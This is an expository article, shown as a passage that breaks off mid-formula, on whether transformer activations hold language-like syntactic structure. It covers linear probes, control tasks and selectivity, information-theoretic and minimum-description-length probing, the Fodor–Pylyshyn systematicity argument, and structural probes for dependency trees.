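# Testing for Language-Like Structure in Transformer Activations: Probes, Sparse Features and Clusters

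## What it means for a hidden state to have language-like structure

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a 2017 design that turns each word or word fragment (a *token*) into a long list of numbers and then revises that list layer after layer. Linguists describe sentences as words that stand in grammatical relations, such as subject and object, and that combine into phrases. Researchers use three main kinds of test to look for something like this description in the lists of numbers. They train small models, called *probes*, to predict grammatical properties from the numbers. They break the lists down into a large dictionary of simpler components, called *sparse features*. They also sort the lists into clusters and study the clusters as though they were words. Positive results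 are common, but their interpretation depends largely on the meaning of "language-like structure", a phrase people use in at least four senses.

### From words to hidden states

Given the sentence "cats chase dogs", with one token per word, a transformer first looks up a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of entries for each token. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. It compares the query of "chase" with the keys of the tokens that "chase" can attend to, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of those tokens' values to the vector for "chase". This is how information about "cats" gets into the vector for "chase". In the second step, a small neural network processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to that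 vector.

The vector that a token has after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer, and together these vectors are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "dogs" can contain information from the whole sentence, but the state at "cats" cannot contain any from "dogs". A model with 40 layers has 120 hidden states for this three-word sentence, so anyone describing "the" representation of the sentence has to specify which of them they mean.

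Attention takes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its items. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that shuffling the keys and values together leaves the output for any query unchanged. So a transformer that attends to its whole input and has no position information gives the same output for any two inputs with the same tokens in a different order. It cannot even recognise the pattern ab, abab, ababab. Designers therefore supply position information separately. This gives the transformer word order, but does not establish that it turns word order into grammar.

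### Trees

Linguists usually draw a sentence's grammar as a tree. A *constituency tree* groups words into phrases, and phrases into bigger phrases. In "cats chase dogs", the verb phrase "chase dogs" combines with the noun phrase "cats" to make the sentence. A *dependency tree* has no phrases and links each word, except one called the root, to the word it depends on. In the same sentence, the root is "chase", and the other two words depend on it, with "cats" labeled as the subject and "dogs" as the object.

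Trees are useful because a word's position in the string often doesn't show which other words it goes with. In "the dogs that the cat chases sleep", the verb "sleep" goes with "dogs", although "cat" is closer. Coopmans and Martin hold that structured representations of this sort constrain how linguistic forms map onto meanings and are central to the human mind.

Without labels, the dependency trees of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same links, "chase" to "cats" and "chase" to "dogs". A test for unlabeled trees could therefore recover every link in both sentences without identifying who chases whom.

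### Directions, sums and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the most popular idea about what hidden states contain. In one version, given by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, every concept has its own vector, and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], the state for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Much of the work on probes and sparse features is based on this idea.

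Adding word vectors doesn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". If "cats" is [1, 0], "chase" is [0, 2] and "dogs" is [3, 1], both sentences sum to [4, 3]. More dimensions don't help, because addition gives the same total in any order. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the same problem affects 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. A system has to register which position each element goes with, as well as the elements themselves.

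One solution is to give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated vectors, so that the sums differ. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models do this, because it requires a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a position. The alternative is a general rule that combines any word's vector with any position's vector. The best-known proposal for such a rule is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990.

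Hidden states also have far fewer dimensions than there are concepts to represent. *Superposition* is the idea that models handle this by giving concepts overlapping directions. For example, three concepts can share a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with a concept counted as present if the state has a positive projection on its vector. With one concept present, its projection is 1 and the other two are −0.5. With two present, theirs are 0.5 each and the absent one's is −1, so the test is correct in both cases. With all three present, the vectors cancel and the state is zero, the same as with none. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once, which is roughly true of text, since most sentences involve only a few of the possible concepts. But it makes testing harder, because a measurement along one direction is also affected by concepts whose directions overlap with it.

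### Four claims

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, a paper about brains rather than language models, gives a useful minimum for calling a system of representations language-like. It needs constituents that act as subjects and predicates, these have to combine into something that works as a simple sentence, and the simple sentences have to combine into complex ones. That is a demand on what the representations consist of. A lot of the evidence about transformers bears on something weaker, or just different. The claims in play are these:

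- Decodability: a probe of a stated kind can predict a sentence's syntax, such as its dependency tree, from the hidden states, for sentences that it did not see in training.
- Composition: the states themselves consist of parts in roles. There is a vector for "cats" (a *filler*) and one for the subject position (a *role*), a fixed rule combines them, and the same "cats" vector turns up again when cats are the object. From the parts of "cats chase dogs" one could compute the state for "dogs chase cats".
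- Use: the model's output depends on that structure. Edit the state so that dogs become the subject, and the model continues as if the input had been "dogs chase cats".
- Shared statistics: the states show some numerical regularity that also occurs in language, for example a few clusters that turn up constantly and a long tail of rare ones, as with words.

Being able to decode structured information from a hidden state does not show that the state itself has compositional structure. A dashboard warning light can mean "the left rear door is open" even though no part of the light means "door". Also, if a state stores only a sentence's words in order, a strong enough probe can work out the syntax tree from those words, as a parser can from printed text. The probe's success then does not show that the state encodes the tree.

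A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful probe establishes little beyond the first condition. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, but people use only the information about the streets to navigate.

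### Three hard cases

Definitions like these are only worth having if they sort awkward cases, so here are three.

The first is a lookup table with one arbitrary vector per sentence. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a language of four sentences as a thought experiment. In an adapted version, the sentences are "cats chase cats", "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs", and each is assigned a random vector with a few hundred entries. A linear probe can learn any labeling of these vectors, whether by subject or at random, and it will score 100% if the test reuses the same sentences. If one sentence is held out of training, though, the probe can do no better than chance on it, because that sentence's vector has no relation to the others. "Unseen data" in the definition of decodability must therefore mean unseen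 sentences, not new occurrences of old ones. The composition claim fails, even though a model with this table could answer every question about the four sentences correctly.

The second case is the bag of words, the plain sum from the running example, which has parts but no roles. A probe on it can still score well on a test of syntax. If "dogs chase cats" makes up 90% of the sentences in a collection of texts and "cats chase dogs" the other 10%, a probe that always answers "dogs" for the subject is right 90% of the time, even though the sum is identical for both sentences. The usual measure of what the state contributes is mutual information, the uncertainty about the subject minus the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Here the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits both before and after looking at the state, so the mutual information is zero despite the 90% accuracy.

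In natural text, word meanings often hint at grammatical roles. For example, "people" is a more likely subject of "eat" than "soup" is. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about published results. Researchers have mostly judged syntactic probes by aggregate scores over large collections of natural text, which leaves it unclear whether the probes find abstract syntax or other, heuristic or statistical cues. The traditional remedy is a sentence like Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but has almost no helpful word associations.

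In the third case, a state stores a perfect parse that the model never uses. Suppose some entries in the vector hold the tree, with words correctly bound to roles, and every later layer multiplies those entries by zero. The state meets the criteria of decodability and composition but fails the criterion of use. Similar gaps between decodability and use appear in trained models. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which probes recovered properties unrelated to task performance, even properties that were random noise in the input. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a transformer on a task with recombinable hidden variables. A probe could decode the variables from the activations, but the model still failed on unfamiliar kinds of task. It succeeded only after the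 experimenters added a separate network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives a weaker hint in the same direction. It reports that language models reliably develop compositional representations of adjective–noun phrases but do not consistently succeed on the corresponding tasks. The models may still use these representations, since they can fail a task for other reasons, but one cannot infer success on the task from the representation.

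These cases weaken the shared-statistics claim most. In the lookup table, every vector occurs exactly as often as its sentence. If we assign each word in a text one random vector, the vectors follow the same frequency law as the words. Shuffling all the words in the text destroys the grammar but leaves the counts unchanged. A regularity in the counts therefore does not imply decodable syntax, roles or use.

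### The argument from systematicity

The demand for composition, as opposed to mere decodability, goes back to a philosophical argument of the 1980s, when *connectionism* was the name for neural-network models of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set out to show that such models could not be right about thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue as follows:

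1. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents its content. Connectionists and their opponents agreed on this.
2. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. This is no accident. Somebody who learned English from a huge phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say the reverse. Real speakers are never like that, and an account of the mind has to explain why.
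4. Shared parts explain it. If both thoughts consist of the same constituents in a different arrangement, and each constituent contributes the same meaning in both places, then the capacity for one brings the capacity for the other. If the two representations are unrelated atoms, there is no more reason to expect this than to expect that understanding "rabbit" brings understanding of "tree".
5. No other explanation is on offer, so mental representations have constituents.
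6. The states of a connectionist network have only causal links to each other and no part–whole relations. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network.

The premise about networks rests on a comparison of two toy machines. In the first, a network, one node stands for "A and B" and excites another node that stands for "A". The "A" in "A and B" is part of the first node's label, not part of the node, and the network would run the same way with different labels. The second machine writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Here the symbol for A is part of the symbol for "A and B", and the rule works by using that part. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a Classical system to have both representations with constituents and processes that respond to those constituents. These requirements are roughly the composition and use claims. The warning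 about labels still applies, because researchers now routinely put structured English labels on sparse features.

They also considered using a separate feature for each word in each role, and they objected to more than the number of features this would require. The set cats-subject, chase, dogs-object, mice-subject, fear, owls-object fits both "cats chase dogs and mice fear owls" and "cats chase owls and mice fear dogs". Telling these apart requires richer features, such as being the subject of a chasing of dogs, and the number of features soon grows towards the number of sentences in the language. The scheme also doesn't explain why a mind that has cats-subject should have cats-object, since the two have no more in common than any other two features.

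Connectionists disputed the premise that networks lack constituents. Smolensky proposed networks whose states combine role vectors with filler vectors, which gives them an analogue of constituent structure. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, though, he accepted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity, while a symbolic system is systematic automatically. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to the many existing attempts to put structured representations into networks and concluded that structured representation could not be the real disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed that a network can implement a symbolic machine, but they wrote that the explanation then comes from the symbolic theory and the network is its hardware.

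Another objection challenges the symbolic explanation of systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Ken Aizawa's argument that a Turing machine can compute over a compositional vocabulary of names and verbs and still not be systematic. Composition doesn't entail systematicity, so symbolic theories don't guarantee it either. The usual answer, which Goodale and Mascarenhas also give, is that one can write a grammar in which only John may be the lover, but it needs an extra rule, so the unrestricted grammar is simpler. That seems right, but it makes systematicity a default of symbolic theories rather than a guarantee. This weakens the case against neural networks, which might have defaults of their own.

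### Behaviour or representation

Much recent work that claims to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn tests only what models do. Vegner and colleagues separate *behavioural systematicity*, the correct handling of new combinations, from *representational systematicity*, which is a property of the internal states and is what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for. Behaviour is unreliable evidence about representation, because a model may pass a test by using shortcuts or fail it for reasons unrelated to its representations. For example, the same kinds of model did much better on the structural part of COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, after researchers removed irrelevant output symbols and similar distractions without changing what the formulas meant.

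The best-known recent claim to have met the challenge of explaining systematicity comes from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who in 2023 trained a transformer on many small invented languages whose words stand for coloured discs and for operations on rows of discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that this is evidence only about behaviour and doesn't explain why systematicity should emerge. In the same way, a lookup table of four sentences handles all four but doesn't explain why there are four and not three. Goodale and Mascarenhas also report that the model does poorly on rules only slightly outside its training range and behaves unsystematically even on many problems within it.

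### What philosophers now disagree about

Sceptics deny different things. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language relies on "supralinear" formats, roughly ones with more structure than items in a row, while the transformer architecture supports at best linear ones. On this view, no amount of successful probing would settle whether hidden states have language-like structure. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, consider how a model gets from one state to the next, and conclude that if language models think at all, they think only by association and make no inferences. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

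*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models matched the way people learn logical rules better than symbolic models with built-in logic did. If having logical concepts is part of having a language of thought, the paper concludes, certain models meet that criterion. This result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether hidden states are composed of parts. McCoy and colleagues test composition directly by replacing a network's states with vectors computed from an explicit formula of fillers and roles, and find that the network's behaviour hardly changes. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests not expecting a single answer, since a network may contain several formats of representation at once.

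Millière (2026) traces these disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Those disagreements surely contribute, but some of the competing claims could also be true together, because a model might behave systematically on some tasks, hold decodable syntax throughout, and bind words to roles in only some layers. Klein's argument is harder to reconcile with the others. If transformers cannot support anything richer than a linear format, then any evidence for tree-like composition inside them must contain a mistake, and the results of McCoy and colleagues cast doubt on that conclusion.

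### What counts as a false positive

A test result is a false positive if it indicates a structure but the claim drawn from it is false. The same result can therefore be sound for one claim and a false positive for another, and each claim typically goes wrong in its own way.

A decodability result is a false positive when the probe's score does not come from syntax in the hidden states. The probe may have memorised the answers or relied on word cues, as with the 90% score above.

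A test for composition gives a false positive if it finds composition in states that do not bind fillers to roles by any general rule. This can happen if the test detects "cats", "dogs", "subject" and "object" in a state but never checks which noun fills which role. It can also happen if a formula that combines parts and roles fits the sentences used to build it but fails on a new pairing, such as "dogs chase cats".

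Tests of whether the model uses this structure typically go wrong when an edit to the hidden state changes the output for some other reason. The edit may push the state outside the range that real sentences produce, so that the model malfunctions, or it may change which words the state encodes without changing their roles.

When hidden states share a statistical pattern with language, the pattern may come from the analysis instead of the states. Some clustering methods produce a few big clusters and many small ones from almost any data, so researchers run the same method on a *null model*, a comparison case built to lack the claimed structure. Even a pattern that is really in the states is a false positive if it is taken as evidence of grammar, since shuffling a text removes its grammar but keeps its word counts.

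## Linear probes and what successful decoding shows

Most of the evidence for syntax in hidden states comes from probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promise and limitations. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that 85% of the 147 studies with probes reported success. Publication bias may account for some of that. A more basic problem is that probes are trained, so a probe's score reflects what the probe can learn to compute as well as what the states contain.

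### How to train a probe

The usual first example of linear probing is part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The label for some words depends on context. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love dogs".

1. Collect hidden states. Researchers run a collection of sentences through the model, whose weights stay frozen, and save the vector for every word at every layer. If the model splits a word into fragments, they can average the fragments' vectors.
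2. Attach labels. Each vector gets the tag that annotators gave to the word. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, has 45 tags and about 950,000 labeled words in its usual training portion.
3. Fit the classifier. A linear probe has a weight vector a_k and a constant b_k for each tag k. It turns a hidden state h into probabilities by the formula p(k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · h + b_j). Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the loss, −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i), as small as possible, where y_i is the correct tag of word i and N is the number of words.
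4. Test the probe on sentences that it did not see in training.
5. Repeat for each layer and compare the scores.

Here is an example of the third step with only two tags and a state h = [1, 2]. If the weights are [1, 0] for "noun" and [0, 1] for "verb", and the constants are zero, the scores are 1 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the word is a verb and 1.31 if it is a noun. A real probe for states with 1,024 entries and 45 tags does the same calculation, but has 46,125 weights and constants to learn.

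The comparison of layers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, as one would expect of a network whose last layer has to separate those same classes. Language models are trained to predict words, and their syntax follows a different pattern. Graichen and colleagues looked at 56 studies that reported where probes for syntax worked best, and they most often reported the middle layers.

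### Why the probe is usually linear

One reason to use a linear probe is to limit what the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Another reason is that each transformer layer computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of the hidden states, so the next layer could pick up a linearly decodable property in one step, though it may not. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

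A linear probe can miss properties that depend on a combination of entries. Suppose one entry of a state is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and another entry encodes the verb's number in the same way. Subject and verb agree when the two entries have the same sign. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so to detect agreement it would have to give positive results for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative results for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The results in each pair add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The probe therefore fails even though the state contains enough information to determine whether the subject and verb agree.

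A probe that can multiply entries can easily detect whether two entries have the same sign, because the product x₁x₂ is positive exactly when they do. This matters for binding because a tensor product representation stores products of filler entries and role entries. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), which tested for roles in three language models, therefore checked its linear results with a quadratic probe. Linear probes can also be less accurate on ordinary syntax. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word each word depends on, a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time, while a probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time.

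### Control tasks and selectivity

If a probe tags 97% of the words in new sentences correctly, the tags may be encoded in the hidden states. But the states may only identify the words, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "dogs" is a plural noun. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without any information about the word's syntactic role.

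Hewitt and Liang measured how good a probe is at this sort of learning. They gave each distinct word a random tag, with each tag's probability proportional to how common it is, and then relabeled the whole corpus. If "dogs" is assigned "preposition", it is labeled a preposition in every sentence, in both training and test data. This control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as real tagging, but no grammatical regularity connects the words to their tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

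The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a recurrent design that predates the dominance of transformers. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a *multilayer perceptron*, a small neural network that puts one or more hidden layers between the state and the answer. These are the part-of-speech results, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
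| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and the large multilayer probe's is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't help. Even the linear probe, which people choose for its simplicity, memorised a lot, getting 71.2% of the random tags right.

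Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real tags. The large probe could have done so, but its 97.3% accuracy may still come from tags encoded in the states. A probe can also be selective without showing that a state encodes how the word functions in its sentence. If the vectors for nouns lie near each other before any context comes in, a linear probe can learn "noun" as a region of the space, while random tags have no such regions to learn.

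Selectivity can change which layer looks better. A linear probe tags slightly more accurately on ELMo's first contextual layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity is lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to get from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) also found higher selectivity at a later layer, in a 12-layer transformer trained on artificial text from a grammar. Their probe predicted how the depth of the constituency tree changes from word to word. On the input vectors, a linear probe got 60.6% of the real labels right and 75.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of −15.2 points. At layer 6 it got 80.3% and 60.8%, which raised selectivity to 19.5.

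Control tasks also rest on the assumption that states contain no information about random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which extracts tags by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The assumption looks wrong as stated, because a random tag is a function of the word, and a state that identifies the word contains all the information the control task needs. However, the tag is not in a form that is easy to extract, so the dispute is about ease of extraction.

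### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the worry about a probe "learning the task" is confused, and that probing cannot reveal anything about a model in the way people hope.

1. Probing is an attempt to find out how much information a state R carries about a property T, such as a part of speech. The natural measure is mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H stands for uncertainty.
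2. A probe can only underestimate this quantity. Its average loss on new data is never below H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe, however complex it is.
3. The model computes the state from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing can lose information but cannot add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
4. Different sentences give different states. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. In principle, then, one can recover the sentence from the state, which means that I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
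5. So the two quantities are equal. The states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know this before running any experiment.

On this view, a perfect probe gives us information about language, such as how far context helps to determine a word's part of speech, but none about the model. For a transformer that generates text, "the sentence" in this argument has to mean the words up to the token in question. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

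The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is weak. In the lookup table of four sentences, each with a random vector, every vector identifies its sentence. By this measure the table contains all the syntactic information about those sentences, and no trained model could do better. Mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is in a usable form. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model might make syntax easier to extract. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction, but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

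Their own experiments illustrate the need for this. They trained the best probes they could on multilingual BERT, a Google transformer that uses context on both sides of a word, and on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, part-of-speech tags have an uncertainty of 3.61 bits per word. The remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so most of the answer was available from the word alone. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's states can't contain less information than the fastText vectors, because they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes couldn't extract everything from a finite training set. So even these estimates, which were designed to measure the quantity of information, partly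 measure how hard it is to extract.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) accepted the information-theoretic framework but still recommended a control. It found that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the representations.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, quantified how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes two. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.

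Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so an honest count has to include the cost of the probe itself. *Online coding* does this without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at the full price. Both of them train the same probe on this block, with the same settings and random seed, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

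L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their states),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

In a made-up example, 16 words each have one of four possible tags. Without a probe, sending the tags takes 16 × 2 = 32 bits. Alice sends the real tags, and separately a set of random tags, in blocks that end at words 2, 4, 8 and 16. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

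| Words sent | Tags Bob already has | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Random tags: probability | Random tags: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Total | | | 10 | | 24 |

After training on all 16 words, the two probes might be equally accurate on a test. The code lengths still differ, at 10 bits for the real tags and 24 for the random ones, because the real tags follow a regularity that the probe picks up after a few examples, while it has to learn the random tags word by word.

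This answers the information-theoretic objection. Mutual information limits how far Alice can compress the labels, but two sets of states with the same mutual information can need very different numbers of examples before any compression starts. If the lookup table of random vectors were larger and every sentence were new, the probe would stay at chance and the code would never be shorter than the uncompressed labels.

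Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was 93.7% for real tags and 96.3% for random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the states encode random tags better than parts of speech. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, it took 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on the input layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. They also tried *variational coding*, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. Its results agreed with the online code, and the probes for real tags ended up much smaller. On the first contextual layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each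 to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones.

Code length still depends on the choice of probe and training method. Any regularity that helps predict the labels also shortens the code, whether or not it is grammatical. For example, because words recur, a probe can shorten the code by learning each word's usual tag. ELMo's input layer, which has no access to the other words in the sentence, compresses the real tags almost thirtyfold.

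### Words that appear in both training and test

A test set of new sentences can still contain words from the training set. If "the dogs sleep" is in the training set and "the dogs bark" is in the test set, a probe that can identify "dogs" from its state can reuse the label from training. Pimentel and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "probe" with no learned weights that looks up each word's label in the training set and guesses the most common label for unknown words. If 5% of the test words are new and the guess is wrong for 80% of those, it scores 96% on a control task. It does less well on real tags, but only because some words, like "love", have more than one.

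To keep a probe from succeeding by memorizing each word's label, researchers hold out words as well as sentences. They remove every labeled example of the chosen words from the probe's training data and compute the test score on those words alone. A control task then becomes unnecessary, because no probe can beat chance on the random tags of unseen words, which have no connection to the training data. The split works best for nouns and verbs. It works less well for determiners, because English has so few that holding out "the" would remove most of their examples.

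Holding out words still leaves similar words. If "dogs" is in the training set and "puppies" is in the test set, the probe may label "puppies" correctly because its vector is close to that of "dogs". For part of speech this may be acceptable, but for a role such as subject it isn't, because some nouns are much likelier subjects than others. Dawlah and colleagues dealt with this by using every noun in both roles and in both positions. Applied to the running example, their design gives a family of four sentences:

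- "cats chase dogs"
- "dogs are chased by cats"
- "dogs chase cats"
- "cats are chased by dogs"

The cat chases in the first two sentences and is chased in the other two. In each pair, it comes first in one sentence and second in the other, so its role can't be predicted from the word or its position. Dawlah and colleagues also held out all the sentences about one pair of nouns in each round of testing, so scoring above 50% required role information that carries over to other nouns. On the full hidden states, linear probes scored close to the maximum in all three models.

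### Controls in work from 2025 and 2026

The figures from ELMo and BERT are old, but the methods behind them are still in use. Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and suspect that growing awareness of the method's limitations, including Belinkov's critique, contributed to the drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the baseline for a probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* applies them to part-of-speech tagging, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses minimum description length.

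Some newer work designs controls around the most plausible shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by identifying a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper reports selectivity as a difference in AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, averaging 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models.

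Dawlah and colleagues also wanted to know whether a small subspace of the hidden state contains roles. A probe on fewer dimensions usually does worse, so they compared their probe with one on a random subspace of the same size. Theirs did worse. To check that a poorly chosen setting wasn't the cause, they tried seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, and chose among them using only training data.

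Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three syntax probes on 32 models. One was a structural probe, which looks for trees in the distances between word vectors. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's input vector from its later states before training these probes. They also trained a control probe on a non-syntactic task, predicting how similar in meaning two words of the same part of speech are.

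Then they checked whether models with better probe scores were also better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. None of the syntax probes predicted the models' accuracy on the whole grammar test to a statistically significant degree. Two of them did predict accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "themselves" with the nouns they refer to. But the control probe, which was trained on something unrelated to syntax, could also correlate strongly with accuracy on a test of irregular word forms. Graichen and colleagues find a similar mismatch across the literature. Models handle some grammatical phenomena much better than others, but probes succeed at nearly the same rate on all of them.

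## Syntax trees as distances between word vectors

A part-of-speech probe handles one word at a time, but a dependency tree involves all the words of a sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests for whole trees by turning each tree into a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the tree, because two words share a link exactly when their distance is 1. So if the distances between hidden states match the distances in the tree, one can recover the tree from the states.

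Words that are close together in a sentence can be far apart in its syntax tree, and vice versa. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

### How the probe works

A hidden state contains much more than syntax, so there is no reason to expect the plain distance between two states to match the tree. The structural probe first multiplies every state by a matrix B, which can stretch the directions that matter for syntax and shrink the others. Its predicted distance between words i and j is ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖², the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors. Training compares this with the tree distance d_T(i, j). For a sentence of n words, the loss is

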